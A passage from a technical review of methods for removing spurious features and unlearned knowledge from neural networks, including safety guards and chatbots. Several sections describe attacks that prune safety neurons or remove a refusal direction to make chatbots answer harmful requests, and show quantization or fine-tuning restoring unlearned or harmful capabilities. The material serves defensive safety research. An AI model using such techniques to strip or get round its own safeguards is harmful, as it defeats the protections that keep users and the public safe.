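Compression often resembles the second case. Engineers who prune a model commonly retrain it on the outputs of the intact version, so the student starts with many of its teacher's weights. If pruning removed a shortcut that the teacher still has, this retraining could restore the shortcut even when the training texts contain no trace of it. Neither study tested this, but it would be safer to remove the shortcut from the teacher first.

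A student model can relearn a shortcut that was removed from its teacher if the training inputs don't include cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Suppose an engineer removes a guard's reliance on refusal phrases, then distils it into a new, smaller guard using replies from WildGuardMix. None of the refusals of harmful prompts in that dataset are harmful, so even a perfect teacher would label them all "unharmful", and the student could learn the same shortcut. The training inputs would have to include harmful replies that contain refusal phrases, which the repaired teacher could label correctly.

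### Spreading safe behaviour over more neurons

A developer can also leave the spurious feature alone and make the safe behaviour harder to damage. Attackers can make some chatbots comply with harmful requests by pruning the few neurons on which refusal depends most. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, try to reduce this dependence as follows:

1. Compare the activations for pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests, and rank the neurons by how much they differ.
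2. Freeze the highest-ranking neurons and temporarily switch off the most important of them.
3. Fine-tune the rest of the network to prefer safe answers over harmful ones.
4. Switch off the next most important neurons and continue, until all the neurons selected in the first step are off.
5. Switch all of them back on.

By the end of step 4, the model has to refuse harmful requests without its original safety neurons. Restoring those neurons gives the model both the originals and whatever replaced them during training.

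The researchers then searched the fine-tuned models for safety neurons again and pruned the ones they found, removing 1% of the searched neurons in each round. The table gives the average harmfulness of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, using the most harmful answer to each request from any round. The next column shows the results of a different attack, which removes a single refusal direction. Over-refusal is the share of 100 harmless XSTest requests that the model refused without any attack.

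| Model | Pruning, 5 rounds | Pruning, 15 rounds | Refusal direction removed | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 2% → 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 5% → 1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 3% → 1% |

The fine-tuned models remained much safer even when the attack removed three times as many neurons. Some of the gain comes from the extra safety training alone. In Gemma, the same fine-tuning without switching off any neurons lowered the score for the pruning attack from 0.71 to 0.52, about 40% of the full improvement. Fine-tuning with random neurons switched off lowered it to 0.50.

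The fine-tuning data included 150 other harmless requests from XSTest, which may explain the low over-refusal. The models may have learned to handle this kind of request without becoming better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones in general.

These attacks remove the neurons most important for safety. Compression usually removes the weights that matter least on its calibration data, which the study did not test. Whether the method would help there depends on how the new neurons work together with the old ones. Suppose compression has a 30% chance of breaking each of the two groups, independently. Refusals would then fail 9% of the time if either group can produce them on its own, and 51% of the time if both are needed. The training encourages the first arrangement, because the new neurons had to work while the old ones were off.

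Spreading a behaviour across more neurons may also make it harder to separate from other features. Suppose a shortcut depends on 1,000 of a network's 100,000 neurons. If safe behaviour depends on 1% of the network's neurons, the two would share about 10 neurons by chance. If it depends on 5%, they would share about 50. An engineer who avoids deleting any neuron that matters for safety would then have to leave more of the shortcut in place. But deleting a shared neuron should do less harm when other neurons can take over its function.

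The problem is probably worse when the feature to be removed is over-refusal. Wang and colleagues corrected the false-refusal vector to protect one direction for true refusals, but this may not be enough if refusal no longer depends on a single direction. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko show that safe behaviour depends less on the neurons and directions that the attacks can find. They did not measure entanglement, and they caution that they did not directly measure how widely safe behaviour had spread.

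A developer could combine the two strategies by concentrating the spurious feature in a few dedicated weights and giving the safe behaviour several ways to work. None of these studies tried both at once.

### What each method requires

| Method | What the developer must know or have | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking | The target, with labels for some target examples and some others | Training from the start, with about 6% more computation |
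| Sparse Concept Anchoring | The target, with a few labels that may be noisy | Penalties adjusted by hand during training |
| Large learning rate | Exceptions to the shortcut in the training data, and a test set without the correlation | Several training runs to find a good rate |
| Distillation from a suppressed teacher | The target, a way to suppress it, and inputs that show the difference | Up to the cost of training a new student |
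| Addition by Subtraction | The safe behaviour, with paired requests and preferred answers | Fine-tuning on about 2,000 examples, with a second copy of the model in memory |

Selective Gradient Masking and Sparse Concept Anchoring require the most foresight, because the developer has to name the target before training begins. Developers can often do this for dangerous knowledge, but shortcuts usually become apparent only when someone tests the finished model, as Feng and colleagues did with guards. The developer can then retrain the model, distil it into a new one, or protect its safe behaviour with further fine-tuning.

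Of the five, only a large learning rate does not require the developer to name a target or a safe behaviour. But its effect depends on the exceptions in the data, and it does not distinguish a shortcut from a useful cue that also has exceptions. It could therefore also weaken a safety-relevant feature that predicts the label imperfectly, so a developer would have to test that feature separately at each learning rate.

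## Checking that the right feature was removed

An engineer who has tried to remove a shortcut from a network still has to show that the shortcut is gone and that the safety-relevant feature is not. Each of the three meanings of "removed" needs its own test:

| Claim | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The output no longer uses the feature | Inputs with only the spurious feature, only the safety-relevant one, both, and neither | Adding the spurious feature still changes the output, or the safety-relevant one now has less effect |
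| Nobody can read the feature from the activations | Linear and nonlinear probes, trained and tested on separate examples | Any probe does clearly better than chance |
| Nobody can cheaply restore the feature's effect | Small edits, quantization and fine-tuning, each within a stated budget | The effect returns on inputs with the feature, and not on others |

A guard should fail the second test because it must still recognise refusals. It needs to pass the first test, and also the third if its developers plan to compress or retrain it later.

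### Four kinds of input

Suppose an engineer tries three edits, A, B and C, on a guard that relies on refusal phrases, and tests each version on the same 1,000 replies. The table shows invented results for the share of replies that each version flags as harmful.

| Reply contains | Replies | Before | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content only | 400 | 90% | 92% | 90% | 98% |
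| Harmful content and a refusal phrase | 20 | 40% | 10% | 85% | 95% |
| A refusal phrase only | 480 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Neither | 100 | 10% | 8% | 10% | 40% |
| **Overall accuracy** | 1,000 | 93.8% | 94.2% | 92.3% | 92.7% |

Accuracy ranks edit A first and edit B last, but the order should be reversed. Before editing, a refusal phrase lowered the flagging rate for harmful replies by 50 percentage points. After edit A, it lowers the rate by 82 points. Average accuracy barely reflects this failure because only 2% of the replies contain both harmful content and a refusal phrase.

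Edit C reduces the effect of the phrase to 3 points, but it does so by flagging more replies of every kind. The difference between replies with only harmful content and replies with neither feature shrinks from 80 points to 58. Edit B reduces the effect of the phrase to 5 points and leaves that difference at 80. Of the three edits, only B meets both conditions for selective removal at the thresholds used earlier (a cut of at least 75% and a tolerance of 2 points).

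The engineer needs all four groups to see this. Without the replies with both features, A would look best, and without the replies with neither, C would look better than B.

Twenty replies are too few, though. If a guard flags 17 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its true flagging rate runs from about 62% to 97%. The engineer could insert a refusal phrase into each of the 400 other harmful replies. This would also produce pairs of replies that differ only in that phrase. The same four groups can test the guard's separate verdict on whether a reply is a refusal. With a chatbot, the tester also has to count incoherent answers separately from refusals.

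### Bringing back a suppressed output

A network can pass the four-group test even if a small change would bring the feature back. In September 2026, Samanta and colleagues reported testing this on their small autoencoders, in which features A and B have opposite directions. In 100 of these networks, they froze the encoder, which compresses the 16 features into four numbers, and trained B's output to stay low. They then tried to recover B by changing only its output.

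They again measured detection by AUROC. Across all pairs of one input with B and one without, this is the share in which the input with B gets the higher output (ties count as half). If the outputs are 0.9 and 0.3 for two inputs with B, and 0.5 and 0.1 for two without it, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every pair is in the wrong order.

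B's output is ReLU(s + b), where s is a weighted sum of the four numbers and b is a bias. After suppression, s + b was below zero for most inputs, so the output was usually zero whether or not the input contained B. Restoring b to its value before suppression raised the AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815. For example, suppose s is 0.3 on an input with B and −0.1 on one without. A bias of −0.5 gives an output of 0 for both, while a bias of 0 gives 0.3 and 0. Changing the bias shifts every sum by the same amount, so any difference it reveals was already present in s.

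The recovery was incomplete. At a threshold exceeded by about 1% of inputs without B, the restored output detected only 35.5% of the inputs with B.

A second edit replaced ReLU with the absolute value, so that negative sums became positive outputs. The table gives the average squared error of B's output:

| Output | Error on inputs with B | Error on inputs without B | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 0.397 | 0.000 | 0.505 |
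| Absolute value | 0.229 | 0.912 | 0.159 |
| Bias restored | 0.223 | 0.001 | 0.815 |

The two edits look almost equally successful on inputs with B, but inputs without B show that taking the absolute value recovered nothing useful. For example, with a bias of −0.5, B at strength 0.4 brings the total to −0.1, so the output is 0.1. Feature A points the other way, so A at the same strength gives a total of −0.9 and an output of 0.9. Even an empty input gives 0.5. In all 100 networks, inputs with only A got higher outputs than inputs with only B.

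Testing the combinations also showed where restoring the bias fell short. The AUROC for telling B alone from A alone was 0.946, but it was 0.840 when unrelated features were also present. When A and B occurred together, they partly cancelled each other, and the error on B was 0.375, compared with an expected error of about 0.41 for an output that was always zero.

A small output is not evidence of removal either. Samanta and colleagues also tried networks with GELU, a smooth function that does not cut off every negative value. Suppression shrank the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the AUROC stayed at 0.851.

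### When the encoder can change

Restoring the bias no longer worked once the encoder could change too. In 30 networks whose encoder learned as fast as the rest of the network, restoring the bias gave an AUROC of 0.501, compared with 0.820 when the encoder was frozen. The length of B's direction had fallen from 0.2 to 0.0023, so there was hardly any signal left to recover.

Most of this weakening came from training the other outputs. When the researchers left B's output out of the training, the length still fell to 0.0025. When they also set B to zero in the training inputs, the length stayed at exactly 0.2. B occurs independently of the other features, so it only interferes with their outputs, and training reduces that interference.

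This mechanism may not help with a shortcut. A spurious feature is correlated with the label, so it could remain useful for prediction and survive further training. The bias experiment also requires a saved copy of the old bias, so it can help diagnose a removal, but outsiders could not easily use it as an attack.

### Why a failed probe proves little

In the networks with a trainable encoder, suppression removed much of the information about B, but not all of it. The AUROC of a linear probe for B fell from 0.867 to 0.511, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. But the AUROC of a probe built from decision trees, which can detect nonlinear patterns, fell only from 0.931 to 0.722.

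Noise easily hid the remaining trace. When Samanta and colleagues added noise equal to 10% of the typical size of the activations before suppression, the tree probe's score fell to 0.502. A tester who had used only the linear probe, or only noisy activations, would have concluded that B was gone.

A probe can also fail to detect a feature because it had too few training examples, or because the feature reaches the output through a path that bypasses the probed layer. The tester should at least run the same probe on the unedited network, because a probe that fails there too can't show whether the edit removed the feature.

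### How rounding can undo a removal

The order of the steps matters too, because a network can pass every test at full precision and fail once it is quantized to 4 bits. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made language models unlearn either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. When the unlearning method also tried to preserve other knowledge, the models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

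The table shows how closely each model could continue passages from the books, on a scale from 0 to 100. Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on the books, and NPO is the preference method described earlier. To protect other knowledge, the researchers combined each method with either ordinary training on related text or a penalty for changing the model's predictions on that text.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
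|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, with training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, with penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, with training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, with penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

The retrained model, which served as a control, did not score higher when quantized to 4 bits, so quantization was bringing back something that the unlearned models still contained. On the news articles, GPTQ and AWQ, two quantization methods that use calibration data, gave nearly the same results as plain rounding.

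Rounding can undo an edit. If the largest weight in a group is 0.8, the step between neighbouring values in the scheme that Zhang and colleagues describe is 0.8 / 8 = 0.1 in 4 bits and 0.8 / 128 = 0.00625 in 8 bits. If unlearning changes a weight in that group from 0.23 to 0.21, both values round to 0.2 in 4 bits, and the edit disappears. In 8 bits they round to about 0.231 and 0.213, so the edit survives.

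Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, state the condition for losing an edit that changes a weight from w to w′, with step Δ:

round(w′ / Δ) = round(w / Δ)

Unlearning usually relies on very small learning rates, to avoid damaging the rest of the model, so most weights meet this condition.

A change smaller than the rounding step can survive, although Zhang and colleagues say it has to exceed the step. With a step of 0.1, changing a weight from 0.26 to 0.24 moves its rounded value from 0.3 to 0.2, which is five times the original change. If the weights are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, a change of 0.02 alters the rounded value of one weight in five. The average change is still 0.02, but it falls on an arbitrary fifth of the weights, so rounding scatters a small, coordinated edit as well as hiding it.

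The removal is less likely to survive this scattering if it is sensitive to small changes in the weights. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* that unlearning works only within a narrow range of weights. In one unlearned model, they found that small random changes to the weights affected the loss on the forgotten text much more sharply than the loss on the retained text.

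This problem should affect pruning less, because a weight of zero still rounds to zero. None of these studies tested that by pruning a shortcut and then quantizing the network. Methods such as GPTQ adjust the weights they have not yet rounded to compensate for rounding errors, so they could make some of the zeros nonzero again unless the engineer prevents it. A projection folded into the weights is more like unlearning, because it makes small changes to many of them.

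### Attempts to make removal last

One remedy is to make larger changes to fewer parts of the model. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and updated only the parts with the largest gradients on the unwanted text. For NPO with the penalty, this lowered the 4-bit model's score on the books from 70.9 to 16.1, but it also lowered the score on knowledge the model should keep from 50.4 to 34.9.

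Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, froze the original weights and trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter, with a learning rate at least ten times as high as usual. They then merged the adapter into the model and quantized it. With negative preference optimization (NPO) and training on related text, the 4-bit model scored 58.1 on the knowledge it should keep, compared with 50.2 after ordinary unlearning. Ranjan and colleagues also report stronger forgetting in 4-bit models when they updated only the layers with large gradients on the unwanted text and small gradients on the rest.

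Wang and colleagues simulated rounding during unlearning for the weights that forgetting was most sensitive to. On the news articles, their version of NPO with training lowered the 4-bit score for unwanted knowledge from 51.4 to 34.3. The score for retained knowledge also fell, from 48.2 to 37.2, so the removal was not very selective.

Compression affects some other methods less. *KUDA* (2026) describes a method that changes the model's internal representations, and reports no consistent recovery in 8 or 4 bits. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the model's ability to continue passages from the books stayed close to zero in 4 bits. Its knowledge of the news articles rose by 9.4 points, to 28.8, but remained below the 35.4 of a model retrained without them.

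Whether unlearned facts return can depend on exactly how the compressed model is stored. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) made a 4-bit model forget facts using a separate adapter. Rounding the adapter to 4 bits raised one method's accuracy on the forgotten questions from 0.8% to 15.1%. Accuracy did not recover when they merged the adapter into the model and used a different 4-bit format.

Their 8-bit results are harder to trust. Accuracy on the questions to be forgotten was 0% for every method, including several that had forgotten little at full precision, which suggests a fault in the test. Their remedy kept this accuracy below 5% at every precision, but accuracy on the questions to be retained was also only about 5%, compared with 52% for ordinary gradient ascent. Measuring only forgetting would have made the remedy look successful.

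An engineer has to test the compressed network after the last pruning, merging or rounding step, in the format that users will run. Tests on earlier versions are still useful for finding which step caused a failure.

### Feature damage that perplexity misses

Engineers often accept a compressed language model if its perplexity has barely changed. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a lower value means better predictions. But compression can remove a rare feature with little effect on this average. If a feature is active on one token in 1,000, and removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 1, the average loss rises by 0.001 and perplexity by only 0.1%.

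*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, June 2026) compares perplexity with damage to features in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For each model, Duan trained a sparse autoencoder on the uncompressed version, ran it on both the uncompressed and quantized versions using the same text, and correlated each latent's activations between the two. A latent counted as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9 and as damaged if it was below 0.5.

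| Bits per weight | Gemma: perplexity | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged | Pythia: perplexity | Pythia: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.0% | +1.0% | 98.3% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0.0% | +2.3% | 86.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0.0% | +14.7% | 62.4% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% | +71.2% | 38.0% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% | +371.1% | 14.5% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved while 18.7% of its latents fell below the survival threshold. At 6 bits, nearly half of the latents fell below it, although none counted as damaged. When Duan measured perplexity with more context, the 6-bit model's perplexity was also 3.5% better than the original's. In Pythia, perplexity rose steadily as the latents deteriorated, so it was a better warning sign there.

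Pruning affected many of the same latents as rounding. Duan pruned about 16% of Gemma's weights by magnitude, which gave a perplexity close to the 6-bit model's. The latents lost to pruning and those lost to rounding had a Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with about 0.37 for random sets of the same sizes.

Weakly activated latents were the least likely to survive. In Gemma at 6 bits, 5% of latents in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. Latents that were active more often were also less likely to survive. This weakens the earlier argument that compression should favour frequent features, although that argument was about Wanda, which uses calibration data, while rounding and magnitude pruning do not.

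The result is less reassuring about rare safety-relevant features, because Duan counted only latents active on more than 0.1% of tokens, which left 7,144 of Gemma's 16,384. This threshold would exclude a latent for a kind of harmful request that appears once in 2,500 tokens.

Using a dictionary trained on the uncompressed model has other limits. If compression rotates a feature, the old latent may stop firing for it even though the network still represents it. The old dictionary also has no latent for a feature that compression creates. Correlation ignores scale, so a latent that fires at half its former strength on every token still has a correlation of 1, even though later layers may respond differently. Duan simulated the rounding and did not test whether the changes affected steering, auditing or safe behaviour. A low correlation is therefore a reason to test a feature's effect on the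 output, but it does not prove that the feature has stopped working.

### Fine-tuning as a test

Fine-tuning can show how much of a network's ability to produce a removed behaviour remains. It largely restored harmful answers in the chatbots that Orgad and colleagues had pruned with B-TAP, though some of the new answers only looked harmful and contained nothing usable. The researchers conclude that pruning had made the chatbots less able to produce harmful answers but had left much of the underlying knowledge in place.

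A shortcut that returns after fine-tuning may have been recovered or newly learned, since any network can learn a shortcut from enough examples. To tell which, the tester can take a similar network that never had the shortcut, fine-tune it on the same examples, and compare how many examples each network needs to learn it. If the edited network needs far fewer, it probably still had most of what the shortcut requires.

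The most relevant fine-tuning for a guard is the kind its developers will do. An engineer can train a copy of the compressed guard on the next planned update and then repeat the four-group test. If refusal phrases start to change the harm verdict again, the engineer should add harmful replies that contain refusal phrases to the update. This applies whether the guard recovered the old shortcut or learned it anew.
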